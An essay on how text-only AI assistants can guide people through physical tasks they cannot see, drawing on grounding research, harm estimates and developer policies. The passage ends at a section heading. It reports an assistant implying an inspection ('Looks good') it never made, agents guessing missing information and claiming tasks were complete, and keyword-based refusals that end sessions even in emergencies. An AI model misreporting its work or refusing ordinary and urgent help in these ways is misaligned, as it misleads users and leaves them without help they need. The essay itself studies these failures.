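# Guiding physical tasks by text when the assistant cannot see them done

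## What a text-only assistant knows about a physical task

People ask chat assistants like ChatGPT to guide them through physical tasks such as exercises, bicycle repairs, furniture assembly and first aid. Suppose a person with a weak shoulder asks for a strengthening exercise. The assistant tells them to hold an elastic band, keep the elbow bent and tucked against the ribs, and turn the forearm outwards ten times. A minute later the person types "done, what next?" The message is good evidence that they read the instruction, did something and believe that they finished, but it doesn't show whether they did the exercise correctly. They may have let the elbow drift away from the ribs, twisted the trunk to help the arm, or stopped after six turns. They could have made all of these mistakes and still sent the same message, and people who exercise at home without supervision often make them.

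*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that "practical guidance" was among the three most common topics of conversation. It accounts for around 29% of use, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. That category includes workout plans, but it also includes tutoring, which makes up about 10% of all messages, so the share that concerns physical tasks must be a good deal smaller.

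### Errors, reports and checks

A text-only assistant is an AI assistant that receives only words, typed or transcribed from speech, and no picture, video or sensor reading of the task. An assistant used by voice with no camera running is also text-only, because it can't learn any more about the position of the user's elbow, for example, from speech than from typing.

Two kinds of mistake can spoil the shoulder exercise. An instruction error is a mistake in the instruction, such as a wrong or missing step. If the assistant forgot to mention the elbow, for example, the person could follow every word and still do the exercise badly. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a correct instruction, such as letting the elbow move out of position after being told where to keep it. The assistant can look for instruction errors by rereading what it wrote, but the conversation won't show an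 execution error unless the person happens to mention a sign of it. Vague wording such as "keep your elbow in", which could mean several things, doesn't fit neatly into either category, but it makes sense to count it as an instruction error because better wording would fix it.

A report is what the person says about what they did or what happened, such as "Done" or "I feel it in my neck". A check is an action with a stated pass or fail result that the person carries out to find an execution error. For the shoulder exercise, the person could hold a folded towel between elbow and ribs. If the towel falls, the elbow moved away. This check does not detect a twisting trunk, and the assistant still learns the result through a report, but the person is much less likely to be wrong about whether the towel fell than about whether their elbow stayed in. Outside observation is evidence of the task from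 a photo, a video, a sensor or another person, so it does not depend on the judgement of the person doing the task.

### Where the assistant's knowledge comes from

The assistant is strongest in general knowledge of the task, including the usual order of steps, the mistakes beginners make, and what should happen when a part goes in correctly. This knowledge is about shoulders or bicycles in general, so the assistant relies on the person's reports to learn about the particular one they are working on. Most of the skill in guiding by text lies in using general knowledge to infer what follows from those reports.

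A text-only assistant can sometimes infer from general knowledge what a helper would learn by looking. *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) quotes a helper guiding a novice through fitting a bicycle saddle to its post. The helper says to fit the rails of the seat into a groove, the novice asks how they can fit, and the helper, looking at the bicycle, suggests unscrewing the nuts a bit. The assistant could give the same advice, since rails that will not enter a clamp often mean that the clamp is too tight. But the saddle might also be the wrong way round, or the novice might be looking at a different groove. The assistant would have to ask about both, which the helper could check at a glance.

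A text-only assistant can infer very little from a report like "done". *Proactive Conversational Assistant for Procedural Manual Tasks based on Audio and IMU* (Mahfuz, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for assembling a table and cooking soup that follows the work through sound and motion picked up by a smartwatch. The simulated users sometimes say "Okay, done" after a step. The designers treat remarks like "Okay" as trivially informative, and trained their language model to give the next instruction without waiting for one. They could do this because the watch data showed which step was likely under way. A text-only assistant has no such data, so "done" may be its only evidence that a step took place.

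Mahfuz and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same role. After each period of drilling, it produced an encouraging message that began "Looks good". No camera was running, and the system had only the output of a classifier that detected drilling and sometimes mistook screwing for it. Mahfuz and colleagues list such remarks as relevant but unnecessary. That seems too lenient, because a person who hears "looks good" may reasonably conclude that something has inspected the screws.

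### Grounding, and what each medium offers

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how people find out whether a message has been understood. Grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure that each has understood the other well enough to go on. How much understanding is enough depends on what they are doing, so Clark and Brennan's definition requires both to believe that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

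The process has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. Until that evidence arrives, the speaker cannot know whether the listener missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing it properly, heard it without understanding it, or understood it. Evidence includes nods and phrases like "uh huh", continued attention, and a fitting next turn, such as an answer to a question.

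By these standards, "done, what next?" is a good reply because it fits the instruction and moves the conversation on. But the scale stops at understanding, and a physical task needs one more state, in which the listener has done what the speaker meant. A person can understand "keep your elbow against your ribs" and still let it drift on the fourth repetition. One of Clark and Brennan's examples has the same gap. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump asks them to pick up the spout, describes it as a small part resembling the tip of an oil can, and pauses. The novice says okay. The expert now knows that the novice believes they have found the spout, which is enough to carry on talking, but over a telephone the expert can't see whether it is the right piece.

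Clark and Brennan also help to explain why reports are so short. They argue that speakers try to minimize the total effort both sides spend on reaching mutual understanding. Typing takes more effort than speaking, so a person with a band in one hand will type only as much as seems necessary, which may be too little for the task. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old to work a machine and keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child is satisfied. An assistant guiding a risky step is in the father's position, but it cannot watch the person try.

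How much evidence comes back depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may offer and use them to compare several media.

| Feature | Meaning | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | Yes | No |
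| Cotemporality | A message arrives at about the time the sender produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | No | No | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message privately before sending it | No | No | Partly |

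Typed chat has the advantage that someone halfway through a repair can scroll back to an earlier step. The telephone conveys hesitation and timing. Neither lets the helper see the work, which is the serious loss for physical tasks. Clark and Brennan define visibility more narrowly, as seeing each other, and point out that people on a video call may see one another without seeing what the other is doing. Kraut and colleagues divide what a helper present at a bicycle repair can see into four parts: the worker's face, the worker's body and actions, the objects, and the surroundings. Seeing the worker's face can help the helper notice confusion, but not check whether the saddle is on straight.

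Seeing the work helps the person giving instructions in two ways. It shows them the state of the task, and so when to give the next instruction. It also shows whether the worker understood the last one, because a correct action is evidence of understanding, and a wrong action or no action suggests the opposite. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013), in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, separated these two benefits by having one person direct another in arranging blocks on a screen. In one experiment they rotated the helper's view relative to the worker's, which made it harder to establish mutual understanding but left the state of the puzzle visible. In another they shrank the shared view, which made it harder to keep track of the puzzle. They concluded that sight helps in each way independently. In an earlier experiment with Lego models, pairs who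 shared a view also spent about 15% less time checking that they had understood each other.

A text-only assistant cannot see the task, so it has to rely on the user's word that a step is done. Telephone helpers are in much the same position. As Kraut and colleagues point out, the helper and the worker have to say which object they mean, what state it is in and whether they have understood. Spoken or written guidance can still help. In Kraut, Miller and Siegel's *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks*, workers repaired bicycles more quickly and accurately when a remote expert helped them, and some of the pairs had no video.

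### What the person can and cannot feel

Research on how people learn movements also distinguishes intrinsic feedback, which is what a person sees, feels or hears from their own movement, from augmented feedback, which comes from outside, such as from a coach or a device. Augmented feedback can be about the outcome (knowledge of results) or the movement itself (knowledge of performance). *Early and intensive Motor Training for people with spinal cord injuries* gives walking speed as an example of a result, and how well a person straightens the knee when standing as an example of performance.

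Intrinsic feedback can mislead, especially in beginners. *Valid knowledge of performance provided by a motion capturing system* (Künzell, Knoblich and Stippler, 2025) describes novice gymnasts who balance on one leg with the other stretched out behind. The rear leg is often bent, but the gymnast may feel that it is straight. A video easily corrects this impression. A text-only assistant would receive an honest report of a straight leg, and if it answered "good, your leg is straight", it would confirm the mistake with the apparent authority of a coach. One advanced health-professions learner in *The Perceived Effectiveness of Various Forms of Feedback* rated intrinsic feedback the least valuable kind, because a skill that seemed right might still have been wrong.

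### Why cameras have not removed the problem

Many assistants now accept photos, and some accept live video, but some people still use them by text alone, partly because physical tasks occupy the hands. Cooks often rely on voice assistants to read out instructions and set timers, as *Vid2Coach* (2025) notes, and a cook with dough on both hands is unlikely to hold up a phone. People also don't think to show their work, or don't bother. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), about 40% of the novices given chatbots for laboratory work never uploaded an image.

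Another reason is that widely used products often work without video. ChatGPT's voice feature had 150 million weekly users in July 2026, when OpenAI launched a new voice model for it, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT's 'smartest voice model ever' is rolling out to everyone* (2026). The new option, Live, can listen and speak at the same time and accepts photos, but not video. As of late October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page listed live video only for the older Advanced option, in the phone apps, for eligible subscribers and within usage limits. People can also hold voice conversations in a car or while the phone is locked, when they are unlikely to attach photos. Mahfuz and colleagues cite privacy, the computing that video requires, and the discomfort of wearing a headset through a long job as reasons for designers to leave video out.

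An assistant may fail to help even when a camera is on. For *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on her blanket. She first used ChatGPT's voice mode with her phone's camera running. It told her that the area in view looked clean and that she was "good to go". It never asked her to move the camera, and it spoke only after she did. She then called a human volunteer over video, who asked her to back up, had her put a hand on the bed below the camera as a reference point, directed the hand to the right and found the stain. A single case gives little indication of how often such failures occur. Research prototypes such as *Pro²Assist* (2026) are designed to follow the user's steps continuously and offer help unprompted.

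Even an assistant with perfect sight would depend on the person to report errors and sensations that are not visible. A nut that is finger-tight can look the same as one tightened with a wrench. *Pro²Assist* describes actions that look alike but have opposite effects; tightening and loosening a screw would be one such pair. Künzell and colleagues explain that people feel force and muscle tension through their own senses. Pain is visible only through reactions such as a wince.

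### The order of the work

The assistant cannot count on noticing a mistake, and some mistakes do harm before anyone has time to type, so it must first decide whether to guide the task at all. If it goes ahead, it gives instructions that are hard to carry out wrongly, then asks for checks whose results the person can report reliably, such as the towel under the elbow. After the checks, it gives feedback and should claim no more than the results support. If an important doubt remains, it seeks observation from a camera, a sensor or someone else in the room.

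## Deciding whether to guide, guide with conditions or hand over

Before giving any instructions, an assistant can choose to guide the task, guide it on stated conditions ("only if you have a voltage tester"), or hand it over to a professional, an emergency service or another person who can see it. This choice is better based on what mistakes this particular person could make, and whether anyone would notice them in time, than on how dangerous the task sounds. Chopping onions involves a sharp knife, but the cook can see where the blade is. Someone replacing a socket mostly uses a screwdriver, but could leave a loose wire behind the faceplate that goes unnoticed for months before it overheats.

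### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long asked this using a method called failure mode and effects analysis. The US military set it out in a 1949 procedure, and the current international standard is IEC 60812. A team lists the steps of a process, the ways each step could fail, and the effects of each failure. In the most common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency, and detection. A detection score of 10 means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

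The method is useful here because it scores detection separately. Factories use gauges and inspectors to detect mistakes, but a text-only assistant guiding someone at home has to rely largely on the person who made the mistake to notice it.

The multiplication is harder to defend. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying treats it as if it were. Suppose someone replacing a socket might touch a live wire (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 8) or crumble some plaster that the faceplate will hide (severity 2, occurrence 9, detection 9). The live wire scores 160 and the plaster 162, so the team would deal with the plaster first. Very different failures can also tie, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different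 products. In 2019, the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

### Expected harm

A simpler calculation keeps the idea of detection and replaces the scores with estimates of real quantities. For each possible error:

expected harm = probability of error × probability that nobody notices in time × harm

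Adding up the results gives a figure for the whole task. "In time" means before the harm becomes irreversible. The middle term has to be the chance of missing the error once the person has made it. That chance may be much higher than it first seems, because the same false belief often causes both the error and the failure to notice it. Someone who trusts a wrong label in the fuse box will turn off the wrong circuit and see no reason to test the wires.

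A harm score twice as high should mean twice as much harm, so the table below counts a scraped knuckle as 1, a broken wrist as 100 and a death as 10,000. The harm column gives the average harm from an unnoticed error, because most such errors end better than the worst case. All the figures are guesses meant to illustrate the calculation.

| Task | Error | Chance of error | Chance nobody notices in time | Average harm | Expected harm |
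|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle front wheel | Axle not fully seated in the fork | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle front wheel | Clamping lever left too loose | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Bicycle front wheel | Rim brake left open | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Mains socket | Wires still live | 0.04 | 0.50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Mains socket | Wire loose in its terminal | 0.10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 |
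| Mains socket | Earth wire left off | 0.02 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Bleeding wound | Pressure too light or in the wrong place | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Bleeding wound | Pressing on an object stuck in the wound | 0.02 | 0.50 | 200 | 2 |

**The bicycle wheel** comes to 0.5. A badly fitted front wheel can cause a serious fall, but not until someone rides the bicycle. Before then, the assistant can ask the person to do checks, such as lifting the front of the bicycle and hitting the tyre downwards to see whether the wheel shifts. If the checks caught nine out of ten of the errors the person would otherwise miss, the total would fall to 0.05. The assistant should guide this task.

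**The mains socket** has an expected harm of about 3, two thirds of it from the chance that the wires are still live. A live wire looks exactly like a dead one, so the person may discover the error by touching it, with no time to stop before being harmed. Even if every other step went perfectly, the expected harm would still be 2, four times the total for the bicycle wheel. One step that the person cannot check or undo therefore determines the answer for the whole task, however easy the rest is.

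A voltage tester lets the person check that step. They try it on a wire or socket known to be live, then on the wires they are about to touch, then on the live one again, because a tester with a flat battery would show nothing even on a live wire. Suppose this cuts the chance of missing a live wire from 0.50 to 0.02, tugging each wire cuts the chance of missing a loose one to 0.30, and a plug-in socket tester cuts the chance of missing an absent earth to 0.10. The total falls to 0.4, slightly below that of the unchecked bicycle wheel. The assistant might reasonably guide someone who has the testers, where local law allows people to do the job themselves, but it should hand over to an electrician if the person doesn't have them.

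**The bleeding wound** has an expected harm of 152 with guidance, about fifty times the figure for the socket. An assistant that refused everything above some limit would refuse this task first, even though the wound is already bleeding and the socket can wait for an electrician. Suppose that without guidance the person has a 0.6 chance of failing to press properly, perhaps because they dab at the wound or keep lifting the cloth to look, and a 0.8 chance of not realising in time. The expected harm would then be 480. Guidance removes more than two thirds of that, even though the assistant can't see where the hand is.

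The assistant should therefore compare guiding with what will happen if it doesn't. Leaving the socket alone does very little harm, so even a modest risk is a reason not to guide. With the wound, the assistant can be wrong fairly often and still do good. Both conclusions would hold even if the guesses were a long way out.

### Refusing whole classes of task

Designers have often decided in advance which kinds of task an assistant will refuse. Amazon ran a competition in which university teams built assistants, called TaskBots, that guided users of its Alexa voice service through cooking and do-it-yourself projects. Under the *TaskBot Challenge Rules* for the 2023 contest, a TaskBot "must decline tasks that could cause harm to users or their property" and had to stop the interaction after such a request. Amazon could audit the entries for compliance and disqualify any it judged to have caused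 harm.

Nobody could have applied that wording literally, because almost any cooking "could" cause harm. *Advancing conversational task assistance* (Agichtein, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) lists making guacamole and folding origami as the sample tasks at the live finals, and making guacamole usually involves cutting an avocado with a knife. The teams needed a narrower rule, and they mostly based it on the words of the request. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) describes TacoBot, an entry in the first competition. It compared each request with a list of forbidden keywords from Amazon and with more than 10,000 wikiHow article titles that the team had labelled. If the request matched a dangerous task, TacoBot ended the session. If it called for professional knowledge, especially legal, medical or financial, TacoBot steered the user towards another task.

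There is a good case for refusing in those circumstances. The assistants served strangers by voice, and Amazon forbade them to ask for personal data, so it was hard to tell whether a child was speaking. They also misheard people. *ISABEL* (Sicilia, Asano and colleagues, 2023) reports at least one speech recognition error in 13% of the dialogues the team sampled from its own entry. Unlike a refusal, guidance with conditions would have depended on people reporting honestly, and someone who wants the instructions badly enough can claim to own a voltage tester. A refusal can also be the most useful answer if it sends the person to an electrician who does the job properly.

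It is hard to tell from the wording of a request what errors a person might make in the task. Amazon gave the 2023 teams a classifier for harmful requests, and Agichtein and colleagues list "How to build a closet?" among the good examples and "How can I make a gun?" among the harmful ones. This is a sensible way to separate harmless purposes from harmful ones, but building a closet usually involves using a saw and fixing something heavy to a wall. The classifier had no category for requests from people who wouldn't notice that the fixing was loose.

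Keyword matching can also flag people who should be helped. Sicilia and colleagues' final list had 2,246 keywords that suggested a task might be unsafe. One of their examples for dangerous tasks was "poison", which would match a question about clearing poison ivy as well as one about making a poison. They concluded that a system needs to consider a keyword's context to reduce such false alarms, and suggested rewriting instructions to remove the unsafe part where possible. Their dataset of possible policy violations also had a category for emergencies, with the example "There's a gas leak in my house. What should I do?" Ending the session there would be the worst response, since the person is already in danger and a single sentence could get them out of the house.

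### Guiding with conditions

A condition is worth stating if it makes an error less likely, easier to notice or less harmful. "Only if you have done this before" makes an error less likely, and "only if you have a tester" makes it easier to notice. "Only with someone else in the house" may reduce the harm, because the other person can call for help. Saying "be careful" or giving a general warning that electricity is dangerous does little to change any of the three.

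The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong. The assistant should admit its lack of training, suggest precautions and keep to generally accepted advice. When someone asks directly about something dangerous, it should weigh the risk and the skill the person would need to manage it. These instructions date from October 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document twice since.

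Two of the examples show how much the right response depends on the task. In one, a person on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw. The approved reply assumes that they are new to it and recommends "professional guidance to ensure you handle this tool safely". In the other, a person asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and the same recommendation is marked as a violation because it "refuses to be helpful". The approved reply says that their grip looks a little loose and suggests a video on handling knives. This difference seems right, because a beginner's first mistake with a chainsaw may be irreversible, while a cook can stop and adjust a loose grip. But the assistant could comment on the grip only because it had a picture. With text alone, it would have to describe a good grip and let the cook compare.

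OpenAI also aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". The limits depend on a hierarchy of rules. The instructions about immediate physical harm are at the top level, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can override them. The rule against definitive medical or legal advice is lower, and a company can explicitly change it. A physiotherapy service could therefore allow more specific advice about a shoulder than ChatGPT gives by default, but it couldn't remove the caution about immediate injury.

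The later revisions add two conditions that matter for physical tasks. Under the December 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the assistant should refuse to take part in dangerous activities with users aged 13 to 17, offer safer alternatives and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The August 2026 version adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". To be clear about its limits, a text-only assistant should tell the person before they start that it can't see the work.

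The weakness of any condition is that the assistant has to take the person's word that it has been met. The wording of the question can help. If the assistant asks "Do you have a voltage tester?", anyone who wants to get on with the job may just say yes. It is harder for someone without a tester to invent an answer to "What will you use to check that the wires are dead?", and a reply like "I'll just flip the switch" shows that they don't plan to test the wires properly.

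The assistant can also hand over part of a task and guide the rest. If someone wants to replace a socket because a lamp has stopped working in it, the assistant can first ask them to try the lamp in another socket and look for a tripped switch in the fuse box. Neither check involves touching a wire, and either may show that the socket is fine. If it isn't, the assistant can leave the replacement to an electrician, who will get a better description of the fault.

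### Guiding because silence also harms

A refusal protects people only if it leads them to do something safer. Mahfuz and colleagues describe the layperson's choice as one between professional help and tedious trial and error. They offer no data for this, but people might go ahead alone because a professional costs too much, the wait is long, or they believe the job is simple. Many would probably look for a video. A good video shows hand movements far better than text can, but someone whose wall has three wires when the one on screen has two can't ask why, and may have to guess when a wrong guess is most dangerous.

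The socket figures show how much this matters. Suppose that people who go ahead after a refusal use no tester, and so face an expected harm of 3, while those who hire an electrician face 0.1. Guidance with conditions gives 0.4. If a fraction *r* of the people refused go ahead anyway, refusing does less harm only when

3*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) < 0.4

which means when *r* is below about 10%. If a quarter of the people who receive guidance ignore the conditions, the expected harm of guiding rises to 1.05, and refusing is better until about a third of those refused go ahead. So the argument between refusing and guiding turns largely on two facts about people: how many give up when an assistant refuses, and how many do as they are told when it does not. Both must vary a good deal between tasks. A dripping tap probably tempts more people to carry on alone than a gas boiler does.

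The calculation also shows a weakness in the case for guiding. An assistant that helps readily will attract people who would otherwise have hired someone, and each of them moves from 0.1 to 0.4 or worse. The argument that people would have done the job anyway only supports helping those who are determined to do it. When someone is hesitant and asks "should I just get an electrician?", the assistant should usually say yes.

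The case for saying something is much stronger in an emergency, and developers' published rules reflect this. Anthropic's rule, as quoted by Dataconomy, is that Claude should always refer people to emergency services or give "basic safety information in situations that involve a risk to human life". The wording makes this a minimum that applies even when Claude can't help further. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* likewise tells the assistant to urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency or crisis services.

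Deciding how much to say beyond the minimum is harder. When a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the reply that OpenAI approves suggests leaving at once, ventilating if that is safe, and calling the emergency services or the gas supplier. The reply it rejects tells the person to open the windows, unplug the stove, run to a neighbour and, if that fails, try the main valve in the basement. Some of this extra detail is dangerous, though it might look helpful, because unplugging an appliance can make a spark and going to the basement takes the person back into a house full of gas. The approved reply's wording, "You might consider leaving the area", is too soft for someone who may have only minutes. "Leave now, and call from outside" would be better.

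The assistant should keep its instructions short for both the wound and the gas leak. It should tell the person to press on the wound, because even poorly applied pressure can help, but leave out the basement valve, because the person could be hurt even if they shut it correctly. In both cases, it should first get the person to call the emergency number, or have someone else call, because a trained call-taker can question them aloud, work through a tested procedure and send help.

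### Questions to ask before starting

When nothing is urgent, the assistant can usually decide which option is right by asking a few questions. People type as little as they can, so it should ask only questions whose answers could change its decision.

**Who is doing it?** The person typing may be asking on behalf of a child, or of a parent who will do the work in another room. The experience and physical condition of whoever does the task both matter. Turning the forearm out against an elastic band is a mild exercise for a shoulder that is only weak, but it could damage a tendon surgically repaired a month ago. If the person typing doesn't mention any experience, it is safest to assume there is none, as in OpenAI's chainsaw example.

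**What tools and parts do they have?** The answer determines whether the person can do the important checks. The assistant should ask what they have on hand, not what they could get, because someone who has already taken the faceplate off is unlikely to drive to a shop for a tester. It should also ask which version of the item they have. Some bicycle wheels have a lever, some have nuts and some have an axle that screws into the fork, so instructions that are correct for one are wrong for another.

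**Are they alone?** A second person can look at the work, call for help, turn off the power, or take over the typing when the first person needs both hands to press on a wound. Being alone is rarely enough reason to refuse, but it makes any accident worse and should count against a task that involves a ladder or live electricity.

People find it hard to abandon a job halfway through, so the assistant should agree stop conditions with them before they start. A stop condition is something the person can observe without judging their own work, plus what to do if they observe it. "Stop if you feel unsure" is much weaker, because the people who most need to stop often feel confident. For work on a socket, the condition might be "If the tester shows any voltage, or the wires are scorched, or there are more of them than I described, leave the power off and call an electrician." For a bike wheel,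 it might be "If it still moves when you hit the tyre, don't ride it. Take it to a shop."

With the bleeding wound, instructions come before questions. The assistant shouldn't ask any of these questions until the person is pressing on the wound and somebody has called for help, except whether anything is sticking out of it. The instruction can cover that too: "Press hard on the wound with a cloth. If something is stuck in it, press on either side instead." The rule about stopping is also reversed, because stopping is dangerous here. The assistant should tell the person to keep pressing, even if the bleeding seems to have slowed or the chat goes quiet, until the call-taker tells them otherwise or someone with training takes over.

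## Giving instructions to someone whose hands are out of sight

An assistant guiding a task has to choose how much to say at a time. If someone asks how to put a front wheel back on a bicycle, a chat assistant will often send the whole procedure as a list, while a friend on the telephone would more likely give one step and wait. Some of the best evidence on which works better comes from an experiment with toy blocks.

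### The Lego experiment

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) had one student, the director, tell another, the builder, how to assemble ten models from large Lego blocks. Each model had six to eight blocks and didn't resemble any familiar object, so the director couldn't just say "build a bridge". Only the director could see the finished model.

In each of 28 pairs, a director and a builder sat at opposite ends of a table and talked as much as they liked. For half of the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. Another ten directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders later worked from the recordings alone, pausing and rewinding whenever they wanted.

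| | Talking, work visible | Talking, work hidden | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Building time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong or misplaced | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Share of time spent checking (fourth model only) | 5% | 21% | – |

Seeing the work halved the time but barely affected accuracy, which came almost entirely from being able to talk. The recordings didn't save time either. Builders using them took longer than the pairs who talked, and the directors had already spent an average of 274 seconds on each recording.

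The conversations show that the extra time went to questions and confirmations. In one pair with the barrier up, the director asked for a blue block and the builder said "M-hm". The director then said to put it on the four yellow blocks farthest away. The builder asked whether those were the ones closest to the green, and pointed out that the green still wasn't attached. The director said yes to both before going on. In a pair without the barrier, the director asked for a short blue block, looked at the one the builder picked up, and moved straight on to where it should go, while the builder said nothing.

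Builders whose hands were visible could also ask questions without words, by holding a block just above where they thought it belonged and waiting for the director to say yes or no. With the barrier up, they had to put the guess into words. A text-only assistant can ask for something similar: "Rest the part in place, don't tighten it yet, and tell me what it's touching." The assistant can then catch a wrong guess while it is still easy to correct.

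With recorded instructions, the most accurate pair got two of the ten models wrong, and the least accurate got all ten wrong. Even the best pair only matched the worst of the pairs who talked with the work hidden. When Clark and Krych gave the least accurate pair's recording to a second builder, he got nine wrong. This is only one recording, but it suggests that the errors came mainly from the instructions, because the director had left something out or worded it badly and the builder couldn't ask about it.

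### How far the result carries over

A long chat answer resembles the recording, because the assistant writes every step before it learns how the first one went. But the directors were speaking spontaneously, and Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists, who also get no immediate feedback, have learned to write and revise so that readers understand them. A good written answer should therefore do better than the recordings did. A chat user can also write back with a question, but someone who has misread a step usually doesn't know there is anything to ask, and may be three steps further on before something doesn't fit.

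The error rate would probably be higher than 5% with text instructions. The participants were Stanford University students, and both members of a pair could easily name the blocks by colour and size. They spoke to each other, and a quick question takes much less effort to say than to type. After each model, the experimenter showed the pair any mistakes, so they could learn from them before starting the next.

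The most important limit is that the task left little room for execution errors, where someone understands an instruction but carries it out badly, such as by closing a bicycle's wheel lever too gently. A builder could choose the wrong block or put it in the wrong place, but these are mostly misunderstandings, which conversation is good at finding. Stopping for replies should therefore catch many misunderstandings, but execution errors need checks as well.

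### Why the person giving instructions doesn't notice

People are poor at predicting where a builder will go wrong, which makes it hard for a director to make up for the missing conversation by adding detail in the right places. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud while trying to convey one meaning. One sentence, about Angela killing a man with a gun, left unclear which of them had the gun. According to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, 40 pairs worked through 16 sentences each. Speakers believed they had been understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning and listened to recordings estimated 56%, so the overestimate seems to come from being the one who speaks.

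Speakers failed to notice 46% of misunderstandings, but when the listener had understood, they wrongly suspected a misunderstanding only 12% of the time. The university's own account, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, says instead that 46% of the sentences speakers thought had been understood had not been. The other figures rule this out. Listeners misunderstood 39% of all sentences and understood 61%. If speakers missed 46% of the misunderstandings and recognised 88% of the successes, they would have believed themselves understood 72% of the time, as they did.

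The listeners were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood, so asking "Is that clear?" is close to useless. This overconfidence occurs even when communication is impossible. In *The extreme illusion of understanding*, Mandarin speakers overestimated how well Americans understood their Chinese, even after learning that the Americans didn't know the language. The Americans also thought they had understood much more than they had.

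Keysar and Henly deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so the rates don't apply to ordinary instructions, though these are often ambiguous in the same way. "Hold the pipe with the clamp" could mean using the clamp to hold the pipe, or holding the pipe that has a clamp on it. A person who takes it the wrong way will honestly reply that they've done it. The assistant would learn more by asking "What is the clamp attached to now?", because the answer depends on which meaning the person chose.

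### How often language models check

Early chat models rarely asked questions of any kind. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which a person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement.

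Part of the cause seems to be training. Developers tune models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In one widely used set, 13.8% of the better answers contained a question, against 18.4% of the worse ones, so training on it slightly discourages asking. In further tests on open models, more training of this kind made them agree less with people about when to ask. Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more didn't solve the problem. In the emotional support conversations, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human 28%, and often came where a person wouldn't have asked one.

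*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs of real use. Assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as people who played the assistant in a comparison set, while users did so in 6%. The models and the people playing the assistant differed much more in how much they said. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, and the people in 5%. Users corrected the models in 18% of turns and the people in 3%. The comparison is rough because the conversations covered different tasks, but it fits the Lego result in that the models sent a great deal at once and left the users to find the misunderstandings.

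Problems also tended to persist. In one set of logs, about 12% of users' first turns showed that something had gone wrong, compared with 30% of turns that came right after a turn showing a problem. This may only mean that some requests are hard throughout. Even so, it is a good reason to make the next step smaller after one fails.

Newer models ask much more often. *MultiVerse* (2026) withheld information that AI agents needed to complete tasks with software tools. The agents consulted the user in anywhere from 47.7% of cases, for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to 96.2%, for OpenAI's Astra. Not every consultation was useful. Of 30 first messages reviewed from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 22 asked for the missing information, but in some of the others the model had guessed it and reported that the task was complete. The test measured whether an agent asks for something it needs before it acts.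 An assistant guiding someone's hands has the harder task of asking about a step that the person believes is finished.

The assistant's next instructions should reflect the person's answer, but they don't always. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that models can keep a mistaken assumption after the user has cleared it up. If the assistant has assumed that a wheel has a lever and the person says it has nuts, the assistant should restate the correction in its next message ("So there's a nut on each end of the axle and no lever"). The person can then object if an instruction two steps later mentions a lever again.

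### Wording a step

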